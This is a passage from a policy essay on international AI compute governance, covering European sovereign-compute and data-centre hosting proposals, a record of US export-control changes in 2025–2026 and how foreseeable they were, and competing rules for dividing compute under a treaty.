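| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
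| AI coding agents from foreign developers | 3 |

Three million Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, would use 5 to 6 gigawatts, which Leicht thinks is roughly what one major American developer has already scheduled. In 8-bit arithmetic, they would equal about 7 million H100s, or 40 percent of the world's present AI compute. If world capacity kept growing at its present rate, their share would fall below 4 percent after two years and to about a third of one percent after four. Leicht admits that his figures could be off by a lot, and this growth suggests that staying at the frontier would take more than he estimates.

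Leicht expects a first model, some months behind the leaders, soon after the data centres open, and hopes for a frontier model within two years of the launch. Until then the project would need American chips. To stop the United States from withholding them, the members would threaten to withhold the lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that American companies need. Leicht calls this a coercion shield. He hopes Nvidia would lobby for the project, since it wants more customers and would suffer badly if its supplies stopped.

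The United States could respond by persuading members to leave one at a time. For example, it could offer Australia large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht therefore proposes that members contribute most of their share at the start, in a form they could not take back.

As insurance, the project would cost $500 billion, about 2 percent of the roughly $25 trillion that the EU, Canada and Australia together produce each year. If they see a 10 percent chance of a lasting cut-off and a 50 percent chance that the project will succeed, there is a 5 percent chance that they will need it and have it. The project then breaks even on average if a cut-off would cost them 40 percent of a year's output. If they put the chance of a cut-off at 50 percent, the break-even loss falls to 8 percent. A cautious government would pay more than these averages suggest,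 and the members would also own a company that might be very valuable.

The sum assumes that a cut-off and the project's success are independent, and they clearly aren't. If the United States stops selling advanced chips in the second year, the members will have only a half-finished project when they most need their own AI. The project protects them fully only if the cut-off comes after construction is finished. Even then, the chips would age, and the members would have to buy replacements from the same supplier. The coercion shield is meant to deal with this risk, but it would use up leverage that could otherwise help Europe secure access to American models.

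Leicht rejects the cheaper option of supporting a "fast follower" such as Mistral. If the United States locks down its best models, a follower can't study or copy them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, importing the American models is cheaper. This is a strong argument against relying on a follower in a permanent lockdown, but a weaker one for shorter or partial interruptions. A hospital that loses its American model for three months would much rather use last year's European model than have none. Leicht also grants that followers provide secure access for uses that don't need a frontier model, and that they slightly reduce American leverage.

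He does not expect his project to happen. He still thinks access deals and mutual dependence are the best course for now, and he gives the price partly to show what real independence would require.

### Hosting compute for leverage

Europe could instead persuade foreign companies to put more of their data centres on its soil. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, reports that the most ambitious proposals would raise Europe's share of world AI compute from about 5 percent to 15 percent within a few years, with more than 50 gigawatts. If world AI compute keeps growing at its present rate, Europe would need about 33 times its current AI compute to reach that share in two years. The EU officially aims to at least triple its total data centre capacity in five to seven years.

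Europe would ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, or a reserved share of computing time, in exchange for sites and power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a single-digit percentage of world compute could give its host influence, if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. An American company that had spent $50 billion on data centres in Spain would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against cutting Spain off.

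This insurance works mainly by raising the supplier's costs. Europe's outside option would improve less, because a data centre full of American-owned chips isn't much use without the owner's cooperation, software updates and models. If Europe seized one, it would have ageing chips and no prospect of new ones. It could run openly available models on them, which might be enough to keep essential public services going during a crisis. The Future Society notes that a computing reserve for such a crisis, and the safe handling of sensitive data, may require European control, whereas foreign-owned data centres might be enough for bargaining.

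The Future Society leaves open six questions, including whether hosting American data centres would give Europe any leverage at all. A threat to switch them off would need many governments to act together, including those whose towns had gained jobs and tax revenue from the sites. The threat would also be weaker if chips and power were plentiful, because a company that lost a site in Spain could move its work to spare capacity in Texas with little disruption.

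The supplier can also limit how much leverage it gives host countries. The Diffusion framework would have done this, whether or not that was its purpose, by barring an American company from placing more than 7 percent of its compute in any one middle-tier country. Germany and France would have faced no such limit, though American companies would still have had to keep half their compute in the United States. Europe would also have to protect its data centres well enough for American companies, and the officials who license them, to trust it with the companies' best models.

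For a smaller buyer, hosting data centers may be the only realistic hedge. It requires land, electricity and fast permits, which Malaysia has, rather than $500 billion. But a small host can't threaten much by itself, and a company with sites in several countries could leave.

### Pooling what the middle powers already have

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's Martin School, describes a dilemma for countries that can't build frontier AI. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the owners can later withhold the best versions, raise the price or steal data. Limiting their use of those systems to stay independent would leave them behind economically and militarily. The blueprint proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers, avoid both problems by developing advanced models together.

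They would pool the compute they have or could soon build, which Abecassis and colleagues think is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up after that would take much more investment. They would also share specialised data and try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but many of them may now have well-paid jobs in American laboratories. Moving enough of them might cost something like the $65 billion that Leicht budgets for staff.

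The blueprint differs from Leicht's project in how the partners would reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues want them to share the early, general stage of training and then bet on research directions where they don't need to match American scale. They also see a market for unusually reliable AI, because industries such as medicine want control over their tools before depending on them. Leicht considers bets on new methods worthwhile but too uncertain to base the whole plan on. He thinks a developer with far more compute is likely to find any better method first.

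The blueprint would be a less costly hedge than Leicht's proposal, but the protection it offers is less certain. A partnership could start with existing supercomputers and stop if the results were poor, which Leicht's proposal would not allow. Even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give the partners an alternative when they negotiated with an American company. The blueprint cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that countries can build together what none could build alone. Airbus is the closer comparison because it had to compete with an established American industry. But the partners would still need Nvidia's chips, whereas Airbus did not have to buy its most important component from its rival's main supplier.

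A credible alternative can change a supplier's behaviour before the alternative is ready. Leicht explains that the United States has hesitated to stop selling chips to China partly because that would push China to make its own. An ally with no prospect of replacing American chips gives Washington no such reason to hesitate, so the ally could face tighter limits than a rival. But a project aimed openly at the frontier could lead the United States to stop selling chips to the project's members sooner, while they still needed them. If the project succeeded, any later treaty would have one more frontier developer to restrain.

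## How far anyone can foresee who will be restricted

The first disagreement about compute rules is over the factual question of how well governments can already foresee how a restriction will affect them. The case for agreeing early depends on their being unable to tell.

The United States changed its controls on AI exports at least five times between September 2025 and November 2026. A rough test of whether anyone could have foreseen who would be restricted is to check, for each change, whom it affected, how much warning they had, and whether an informed observer would have named them beforehand. Five decisions by one government over fourteen months are better evidence about the next restriction than about who will lead in AI in ten years.

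### The affiliates rule

The Entity List is an American register of foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. Stakes were added together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another came under the restrictions without being listed itself. BIS used an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force before taking comments.

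Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026, which gave affected companies a year's notice, a generous period by the standards of export control. But on 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension ran out, BIS filed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which delayed the return until 10 January 2027, so any exporter that had spent October tracing who owned its customers had done so earlier than necessary.

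DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. China's commerce ministry made a matching move on 9 November, when it agreed to keep its own controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months as part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A Chinese-owned company would probably learn more about its position in February 2027 by following those talks than by reading the rule.

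### H200 chips for China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell China the Nvidia H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The change took effect on 15 January, the day BIS published it. Such short notice is normal because American law exempts export control rules from the usual requirements to announce a change, invite comments and wait before enforcing it.

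The conditions put American buyers first. A seller must certify that its exports will not delay any American order, and it may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China, equal to about a quarter of the AI compute China is thought to have. China was still the restricted party after January, but how severely it could be restricted had changed a great deal.

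The relaxation covered only buyers located in China or Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have its application considered for a data centre in Shanghai but could expect a refusal for an identical one in Malaysia. Few people would have predicted that combination from the hostility between the US and Chinese governments.

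### Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS also issued guidance on those overseas subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that since November 2023 sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company operated. The AI Diffusion framework moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When the United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. In the 2026 guidance, BIS told them that it had applied throughout.

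No rule changed on 31 May, so the usual advance notice was impossible. A seller that had guessed wrong about the existing rules might have been breaking the law for months, and Crowell & Moring advise companies in doubt to consider reporting themselves. Careful readers had a clue, because the January rule on H200s had mentioned the presumption of refusal for the same companies. BIS let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, until further notice.

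### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next change affected America's allies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order barred every foreign national from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

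BIS acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and argued that the jailbreak it had seen was minor.

Britain's government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption, because British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost access without warning to tools they were using. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a report in The Telegraph in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected to lift the order for all countries at once, if they lifted it at all. At the G7 summit that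 week, President Macron discussed giving "trusted partners" access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

A form of trusted access came first, but it went to Americans. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

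The order covered only models, so a British company could still buy H100s and run other models on them. But most governments want compute so that their hospitals, companies and armed forces can use AI, and losing the best models defeats much of that purpose. The Commerce Department also acted under the same export control law that it uses for chips.

The order's legal reasoning also matters for compute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies had relied on them. Congress was still considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. A well-advised European buyer in May 2026 would therefore have had good reason to think the United States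 could not restrict remote access in this way, or at least not without new legislation.

Anthropic itself had more reason to expect trouble. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* describes a dispute that had been escalating for months, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute can't fully explain the government's caution, because the German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

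### The November rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Under its provisions on renting, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it applies to linked data centres taken together. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

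The other part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Google could keep adding these chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian, Japanese or British company there would need one.

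Specialists had expected the part of the rule on renting compute. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and the House of Representatives had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier. Morrison Foerster judges that only some of the changes were generally anticipated.

The list of countries was harder to predict, though there were warning signs for Singapore and Malaysia. In the days before the rule, reporters were covering Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations, which Megaspeed denies, that it funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Malaysia announced on 13 November that it was checking whether imported chips had since left the country. Indonesian officials had already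 raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks with no AI chips in them.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce said after the announcement that the country was "prepared". AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details, and that Indonesia was asking companies what the effect would be. Singapore had joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology on 15 November, the same date as the press release announcing the new rule, so joining one American initiative did not protect it from the other. Brazil is the hardest case to explain from public events, because the Megaspeed affair was about Southeast Asia.

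The timing depended on events in Washington that no host government could control. To predict the date, Malaysia would have had to foresee a scandal at Nvidia and a quarrel between two American departments. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), adds that Trump often threatens China over technology shortly before meeting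 its leader, and he left for such a meeting on the day of the filing.

### The record by class of country

| Who was affected | Change and legal instrument | Direction | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals: companies at least half owned by listed entities | Affiliates rule, 30 September 2025 (interim final rule) | Tighter | None |
| Rivals: the same companies | Suspension from 10 November 2025, extended to 10 January 2027 (final rules) | Looser | A year's notice of the return date, then four days' notice of the extension |
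| Rivals: buyers in China and Macau | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips, 15 January 2026 (final rule) | Looser | None |
| Rivals: Chinese-owned companies abroad | Confirmation of the 2023 licence requirement, 31 May 2026 (guidance) | Unchanged in law, tighter for sellers who thought it had lapsed | None |
| Rivals: Chinese companies renting abroad, and the data centres serving them | Licence for large-scale remote access, 16 November 2026 (interim final rule) | Tighter | Three days, or 90 for existing services |
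| Allies and all other foreign users | Ban on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 (letter to one company) | Tighter, for models | None |
| Allies and all other foreign users | Removal of that ban, 30 June 2026 (letter) | Looser | One day before Fable 5 returned |
| Host states: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence for advanced chips, 16 November 2026 (interim final rule) | Tighter | Three days |
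| Other countries in the Diffusion framework's middle tier | Formal repeal of the caps, 16 November 2026 (interim final rule) | Looser on paper | Eighteen months, since the United States had promised it in May 2025 |

### Which parties could see it coming

Anyone who guessed in August 2025 that new American rules would mainly concern China would have been right about four of the five episodes. The fifth, the June order, covered Chinese users along with everyone else. Morrison Foerster describe a clear but uneven long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022. But China could not foresee how strict the rules would be in a given month. Two of the changes loosened them, and the trade talks seem to have affected their strictness at least as much as anything China did with AI.

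Allies could foresee their treatment on chips fairly well. The United States imposed no new licence requirement on chips going to Britain, France or Japan during these fourteen months. But the June order did not distinguish allies from other countries, and the public could not know what might prompt another one. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now values allies for how much they help the United States win the AI race. No published version of that test exists, though one would make allies' treatment easier to predict.

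Restrictions on host states are only partly predictable. All five countries that BIS named in November had been in the Diffusion framework's middle tier, but so had more than a hundred others, so that classification did little to predict which ones would be named. Evidence of smuggling was a better guide, at least for Malaysia and Singapore. The November rule also lets the commerce secretary add any other country after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. India or Vietnam can see that BIS gave a high risk of diversion as its reason, but BIS has not said how much diversion is too much.

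Firms are the least able to predict how they will be treated, because it can depend on an owner's nationality, a customer's parent company or a single government letter. Some can't even be sure whether their past rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Besides the May guidance, Morrison Foerster finds "contestable" assertions about this in the November rule. American ownership protects a company from the new licence requirement in Southeast Asia and Brazil, but it didn't protect Anthropic in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products with little warning.

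These differences matter for an early deal because they affect how much each country would pay to insure itself against restrictions. Suppose a restriction would cause a country a fixed loss and has a probability p of happening. The variance of its losses is then proportional to p(1 − p), and for modest losses the extra amount that a cautious country would pay for insurance, above its expected loss, is roughly proportional to the variance. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. If China is 95 percent sure that it will face restrictions and Malaysia thinks its own chances are even, Malaysia would pay about five times as much extra as China to insure against a loss of the same size. An ally that sees a 10 percent risk would pay almost twice as much extra as China. The probabilities are invented, but a country that is nearly certain whether it will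 be restricted would pay little extra for insurance.

### Whether the supplier was ever exposed

None of these changes reduced the supply of chips to the United States. The January rule protected American orders, and the November rule exempted American-owned companies. But Americans suffered some of the side effects. Anthropic's American customers lost access to its best models along with everyone else, most of them for 18 days, and Nvidia now needs permission for sales it could previously make freely.

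The American government was exposed to retaliation. China's suspended controls on the 16 American organisations cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The two countries' suspensions will run out at about the same time in January 2027, so American officials know that if they revive the affiliates rule, American companies could lose some of their Chinese supplies. This gives the United States a reason for restraint, and the repeated extensions suggest that it works. But fear of retaliation is different from doubt about one's own position, because an official can fear retaliation while being quite sure which country controls the chips.

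Much of the uncertainty in this record is therefore one-sided. Malaysia doesn't know whether it will face tighter restrictions next year, but it has no prospect of cutting off America's chips. Malaysia has good reason to want insurance, while the United States has no similar fear to give it a reason to provide any. To get a guarantee of chips, Malaysia would have to offer something in return, such as land, electricity or better policing of smugglers.

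Only the United States and China could plausibly be uncertain whether they will restrict others or be restricted themselves, because that depends on who will lead in AI years from now. The rule changes are weak evidence about who that will be. If anything, they suggest that American officials still think they have a lead to protect but aren't sure how to protect it, since they made H200 sales possible in January and cut off access to rented chips in November.

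### How thick the veil is

China can be fairly sure that it will face American restrictions, but much less sure how severe they will be. A Chinese negotiator therefore has good reason to ask for limits on severity, such as a guaranteed minimum of chips, and little reason to accept a rule merely because it names no country. Which power will lead in the long run still looks uncertain enough for both governments to accept an even split, if they are as risk-averse as Forethought assumes. If they are less so, some American officials may well already be too confident of leading to accept one.

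Allies have a good idea whether they will face restrictions on chips but are fairly uncertain about restrictions on models. Host states are uncertain about both when restrictions will come and how severe they will be, although the five that BIS has named know much more about their position than they did in October. Firms can foresee the least, especially those with owners in one country, data centres in another and customers in a third. This is a problem for supporters of early agreement, because the parties with the most to fear from uncertainty are mostly not the ones whose consent a treaty needs first.

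A good way to measure how well anyone can foresee who will be restricted would be to ask officials and forecasters, before each new rule, which countries and companies it will restrict, and then score their answers. They would probably do well on China today and badly on host states. If they began to name the next host states correctly, restrictions on those countries would have become easier to foresee too. The commerce secretary's power to add countries to the list will provide such tests. The list would be much easier to predict if additions closely followed public evidence of smuggling.

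Between the United States and China, the main indicator of who will be restricted is the American share of new AI compute, which rose in the first half of 2026. If that share keeps rising for several years and Chinese models fall further behind, American officials will have less and less reason to think the rules could restrict them, and the two countries will have less to gain together from an early deal. A Chinese breakthrough in making fast memory would give American officials more reason to consider that possibility.

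## How to divide the compute and the costs

The second disagreement is over how much compute each party may keep under a restriction and who pays for what the restriction takes away. Treaty proposals say little about either question. The thresholds that *How to Catch a GPU* collects from them apply to training runs, post-training and processing speed, but not to a country's total holdings, so a country could comply with all of them and still own most of the world's AI chips.

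That country would keep a large advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks at chips with built-in devices that check whether their owners are complying with an agreement. It explains that a state with more compute could run more AI research assistants, find better algorithms and so get more out of a training run capped at the same size. An agreement meant to keep rivals in balance therefore has to divide the compute as well as cap training runs.

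### Dividing by present holdings

Grandfathering gives each party a share in proportion to what it already has. If a treaty halved the world's AI compute, the United States would go from roughly 12.3 million H100-equivalents to 6.2 million and China from 1.7 million to 0.9 million. This is arguably fair because companies bought their chips lawfully, so none should lose a bigger fraction than the others. It also requires the smallest concession from the party that is hardest to persuade.

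Proposals for AI tend to adopt grandfathering without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes the scenario's rule that participating countries limit growth in their production of compute and robots to fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, nearly 300 times what the world has now. But if every country grows at the same permitted rate, their shares don't change, however large the total. Forethought also suggests that two powers could agree to grow in fixed proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate the other.

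The strongest objection to grandfathering is that it rewards whoever moved first. If the cap exists because a race between the leading countries became dangerous, the countries that raced get the biggest allowances. A country that held back, or was too poor to take part, gets a small allowance for as long as the treaty lasts.

Grandfathering also gives everyone a reason to buy chips before the counting date. If a country with 10 of the world's 100 units bought another 10, its share would rise from 10 to 18 percent. The European Union's carbon market had a related problem because governments gave away most of the early permits free, largely on the basis of companies' past or forecast emissions. Christoph (2026) notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that governments issued too many permits and the price crashed, though regulators later tightened the cap and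 the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent since 2005. The lesson for compute is to measure holdings before anyone knows that larger holdings will earn a larger quota.

Smuggling makes it harder to base quotas on existing compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about a third of China's AI compute was smuggled in. If China declared those chips, its quota would be 50% larger than its legal chips alone would justify, and the United States would be rewarding the evasion of its own export controls. If China hid them, they would stay outside the treaty. An amnesty might still be worthwhile, but American negotiators would find it hard to defend at home.

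### Equal shares per person

Allocating compute by population would reverse the present distribution. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022, while India has about 18 percent of the people. Today's capacity amounts to about one H100-equivalent for every 480 people.

This rule comes from climate policy. In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed "contraction and convergence", under which total emissions would shrink while national allowances gradually moved towards the same amount per person. None of the treaty proposals described so far divides compute this way. The AI Diffusion framework gave most middle-tier countries equal caps, but it ignored population, so India's cap was no higher than Malta's.

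*Plan A by AI 2040* comes closest to addressing this problem when it discusses a cap on robots. China leads in robots, so a per-person limit would shrink its lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has (grandfathering). With chips the interests are reversed, because grandfathering protects the American lead. The review identifies no obvious compromise on robots and predicts that they will be the hardest part of the deal. Negotiators might do better by settling chips and robots together. If one principle governed both, each country would gain on one and lose on the other, which is a little like choosing a rule without knowing one's position.

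Critics of equal shares can reply that nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anyone else because nobody made it, whereas Nvidia and TSMC made the chips and their customers paid for them. But a treaty that caps compute because of a shared danger also rations a risk, and everyone bears that risk whether or not they own a chip. That gives everyone some claim to a share of what the cap permits. I think this claim is stronger for very large training runs than for the chips that run a hospital's scheduling software.

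A more equal division would also be harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused development, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up with less compute than the leader, but only 4.4 months with equal compute. Deterring it in the equal case takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but it is plausible that an equal share would be fairer to China at the expense of warning time for the United States.

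### A guaranteed minimum for every state

A floor gives each state a fixed amount of compute, and the rest is divided by some other rule. The International Monetary Fund allots votes this way, giving every member the same number of basic votes and further votes in proportion to its financial quota. The argument for a compute floor is that a government without compute depends on foreigners for services that its hospitals and ministries may soon find essential.

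The minimum allowances in AI proposals apply to chip owners rather than states. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of the commentary on MIRI's draft, exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. Owners of somewhat larger clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. A country whose residents own no chips would gain nothing from this exemption.

The main difficulty with guaranteeing every state a minimum share is the number of small states. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute, that would take up 19 percent before the rest was divided. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get some 17,000 H100-equivalents. It would presumably rent nearly all of them to foreign companies for income. That may be a good outcome, but giving small states money directly would be simpler.

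### Need and development

A rule based on need would give more compute to poor countries, or to the uses that do the most good. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across countries and steering compute towards beneficial work among the things governments could do with control over chips. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

The moral case for dividing compute by need is simple, since an extra thousand chips would probably do more for Kenya's universities than for Google. But need is hard to measure. A poor country may need electricity and engineers more than compute, and chips sent to a country without them would sit idle. India could claim need because it has many poor people, Malawi because its people are poorer, and Germany because its factories use more AI. Negotiators would have to agree on a formula, and each country would know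 which formula favoured it.

### Permits for sale

Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for these runs in each period, and developers would need enough permits to cover their own runs. The number of permits needed per unit of compute would depend on independent safety evaluations. To use invented figures, a developer with good safeguards might need 80 permits for 100 units of compute, and a careless one 150. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying. If the regulator auctioned the permits, the proceeds could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have neither.

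*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the compute that companies use to run models for consumers, but would exempt training to avoid harming research. MIRI's draft does nearly the opposite, capping training and letting existing models run. They differ because *AI Cap-and-Trade* is meant to make companies waste less compute, while MIRI's draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

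An auction has a good claim to fairness because nobody gets a valuable right for free just because they arrived early. A new company can bid against OpenAI on the same terms, and the public receives the value that scarcity creates.

However, it matters who uses compute, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If one company bought every permit, the world's total compute would be unchanged, but only that company would have new frontier models. Christoph expects trading to move compute to its most valuable uses, but the highest bidder could be an army, or a leading developer that wants to shut out its rivals. Limiting how many permits one buyer may hold would help, but the safety scores would not prevent a monopoly, since a careful monopolist would score well. The scores also require the subjective judgement that Christoph hopes to avoid by regulating something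 countable, and Chinese developers would want to know who was doing the scoring.

Poor countries that received permits free could also sell them too soon, as Russians sold their vouchers. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly argue that universal basic capital, a policy that gives every citizen a right to part of the income from capital, would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer their holdings. A treaty could let countries lease their permits for a year at a time but not sell them.

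### Pooled compute

Countries could also share machines instead of dividing them up, which would give small countries time on machines they could not afford alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, cites the American National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers, which pool publicly funded compute for many users. Sastry and colleagues include a joint AI megaproject in their list, and Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool their compute.

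Whether a pool lasts depends on its terms. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages and fishing communities manage shared resources for centuries without ruining them. In the arrangements that last, what members may take matches what they put in. Arrangements are unstable if members can take without contributing or if the burdens are unrelated to the benefits. This is awkward for a world pool, which would appeal most to countries with little to contribute.

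Rivals may not want to share. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international consortium that exposed sensitive research. Better inspection would not change their minds, because they would object to how the benefits are divided. The same could be true of an American administration.

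### An illustration with four parties

In this invented example, four parties hold 100 units of compute between them, and a treaty cuts the total to 50. Under the third rule, each party gets a floor of 5 units and they divide the remaining 30 in proportion to their holdings.

| Party | Holds now | Share of population | Grandfathering | Equal per person | Floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10% | 30 | 5 | 23 |
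| B | 20 | 40% | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| C | 15 | 15% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| D | 5 | 35% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| Certainty equivalent, equal chances | | | 8.7 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| Certainty equivalent, chances by population | | | 6.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

Suppose somebody with logarithmic utility has to pick a rule without knowing which of the four parties they will be, and is equally likely to be any of them. The certainty equivalent of a rule is then the fourth root of the product of its four allocations. For grandfathering, this is the fourth root of 30 × 10 × 7.5 × 2.5, or about 8.7. The floor has the highest certainty equivalent, at 11.2. Rawls's maximin criterion, which compares only the worst allocation under each rule, gives the same order, with worst allocations of 2.5, 5 and 6.5. Somebody who cared only about the average would be indifferent between the rules, because the average is 12.5 under all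 of them.

If the chance of being each party is proportional to its population, equal shares per person move into first place, with a certainty equivalent of 14.3. The floor drops to 9.6 and grandfathering to 6.6. Measuring compute per head instead of per party would not change this order.

The switch happens because, with logarithmic utility, the best division always gives each possible recipient a share equal to the chooser's chance of being that recipient. Somebody equally likely to be any of the four governments would prefer 12.5 units for each, which beats all three rules in the table, while somebody equally likely to be any person would prefer equal shares per person. The veil of ignorance therefore can't settle whether to count governments or people. Harsanyi counted people, but governments make treaties. Party D would get 17.5 units if the treaty counted people and 12.5 if it counted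 governments.

Once the parties know their positions, A prefers grandfathering, B and D prefer equal shares per person, and C prefers the floor. Grandfathering leaves A with 30 units, compared with 23 under the floor and 5 under equal shares. Under equal shares, D would have more than three times as much compute after the worldwide cut as before it.

A might choose differently if it had some doubt about remaining the largest holder. Suppose that, if it lost that position, it would be equally likely to end up in each of the other three. It would then prefer the floor to grandfathering if its chance of staying the largest were below about 62 percent, but would prefer equal shares to grandfathering only if that chance were below about 33 percent. A moderately worried leader could therefore accept a floor, but it would have to expect to lose its place before it accepted equal shares.

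Trade would soften the effect of equal shares. D would have permits for 17.5 units but own only 5 units of chips, so it could lease permits for the other 12.5 to A, which would then run 17.5 units. More of the chips would keep running where they already are, and A would pay D for the permits.

### What idle chips cost

Any of these rules would leave some owners with chips they are not allowed to use. The best public estimates of what that might cost come from the Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that for a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime, a three-month delay costs about $178 million, a one-year delay $543 million, and an eighteen-month delay $877 million.

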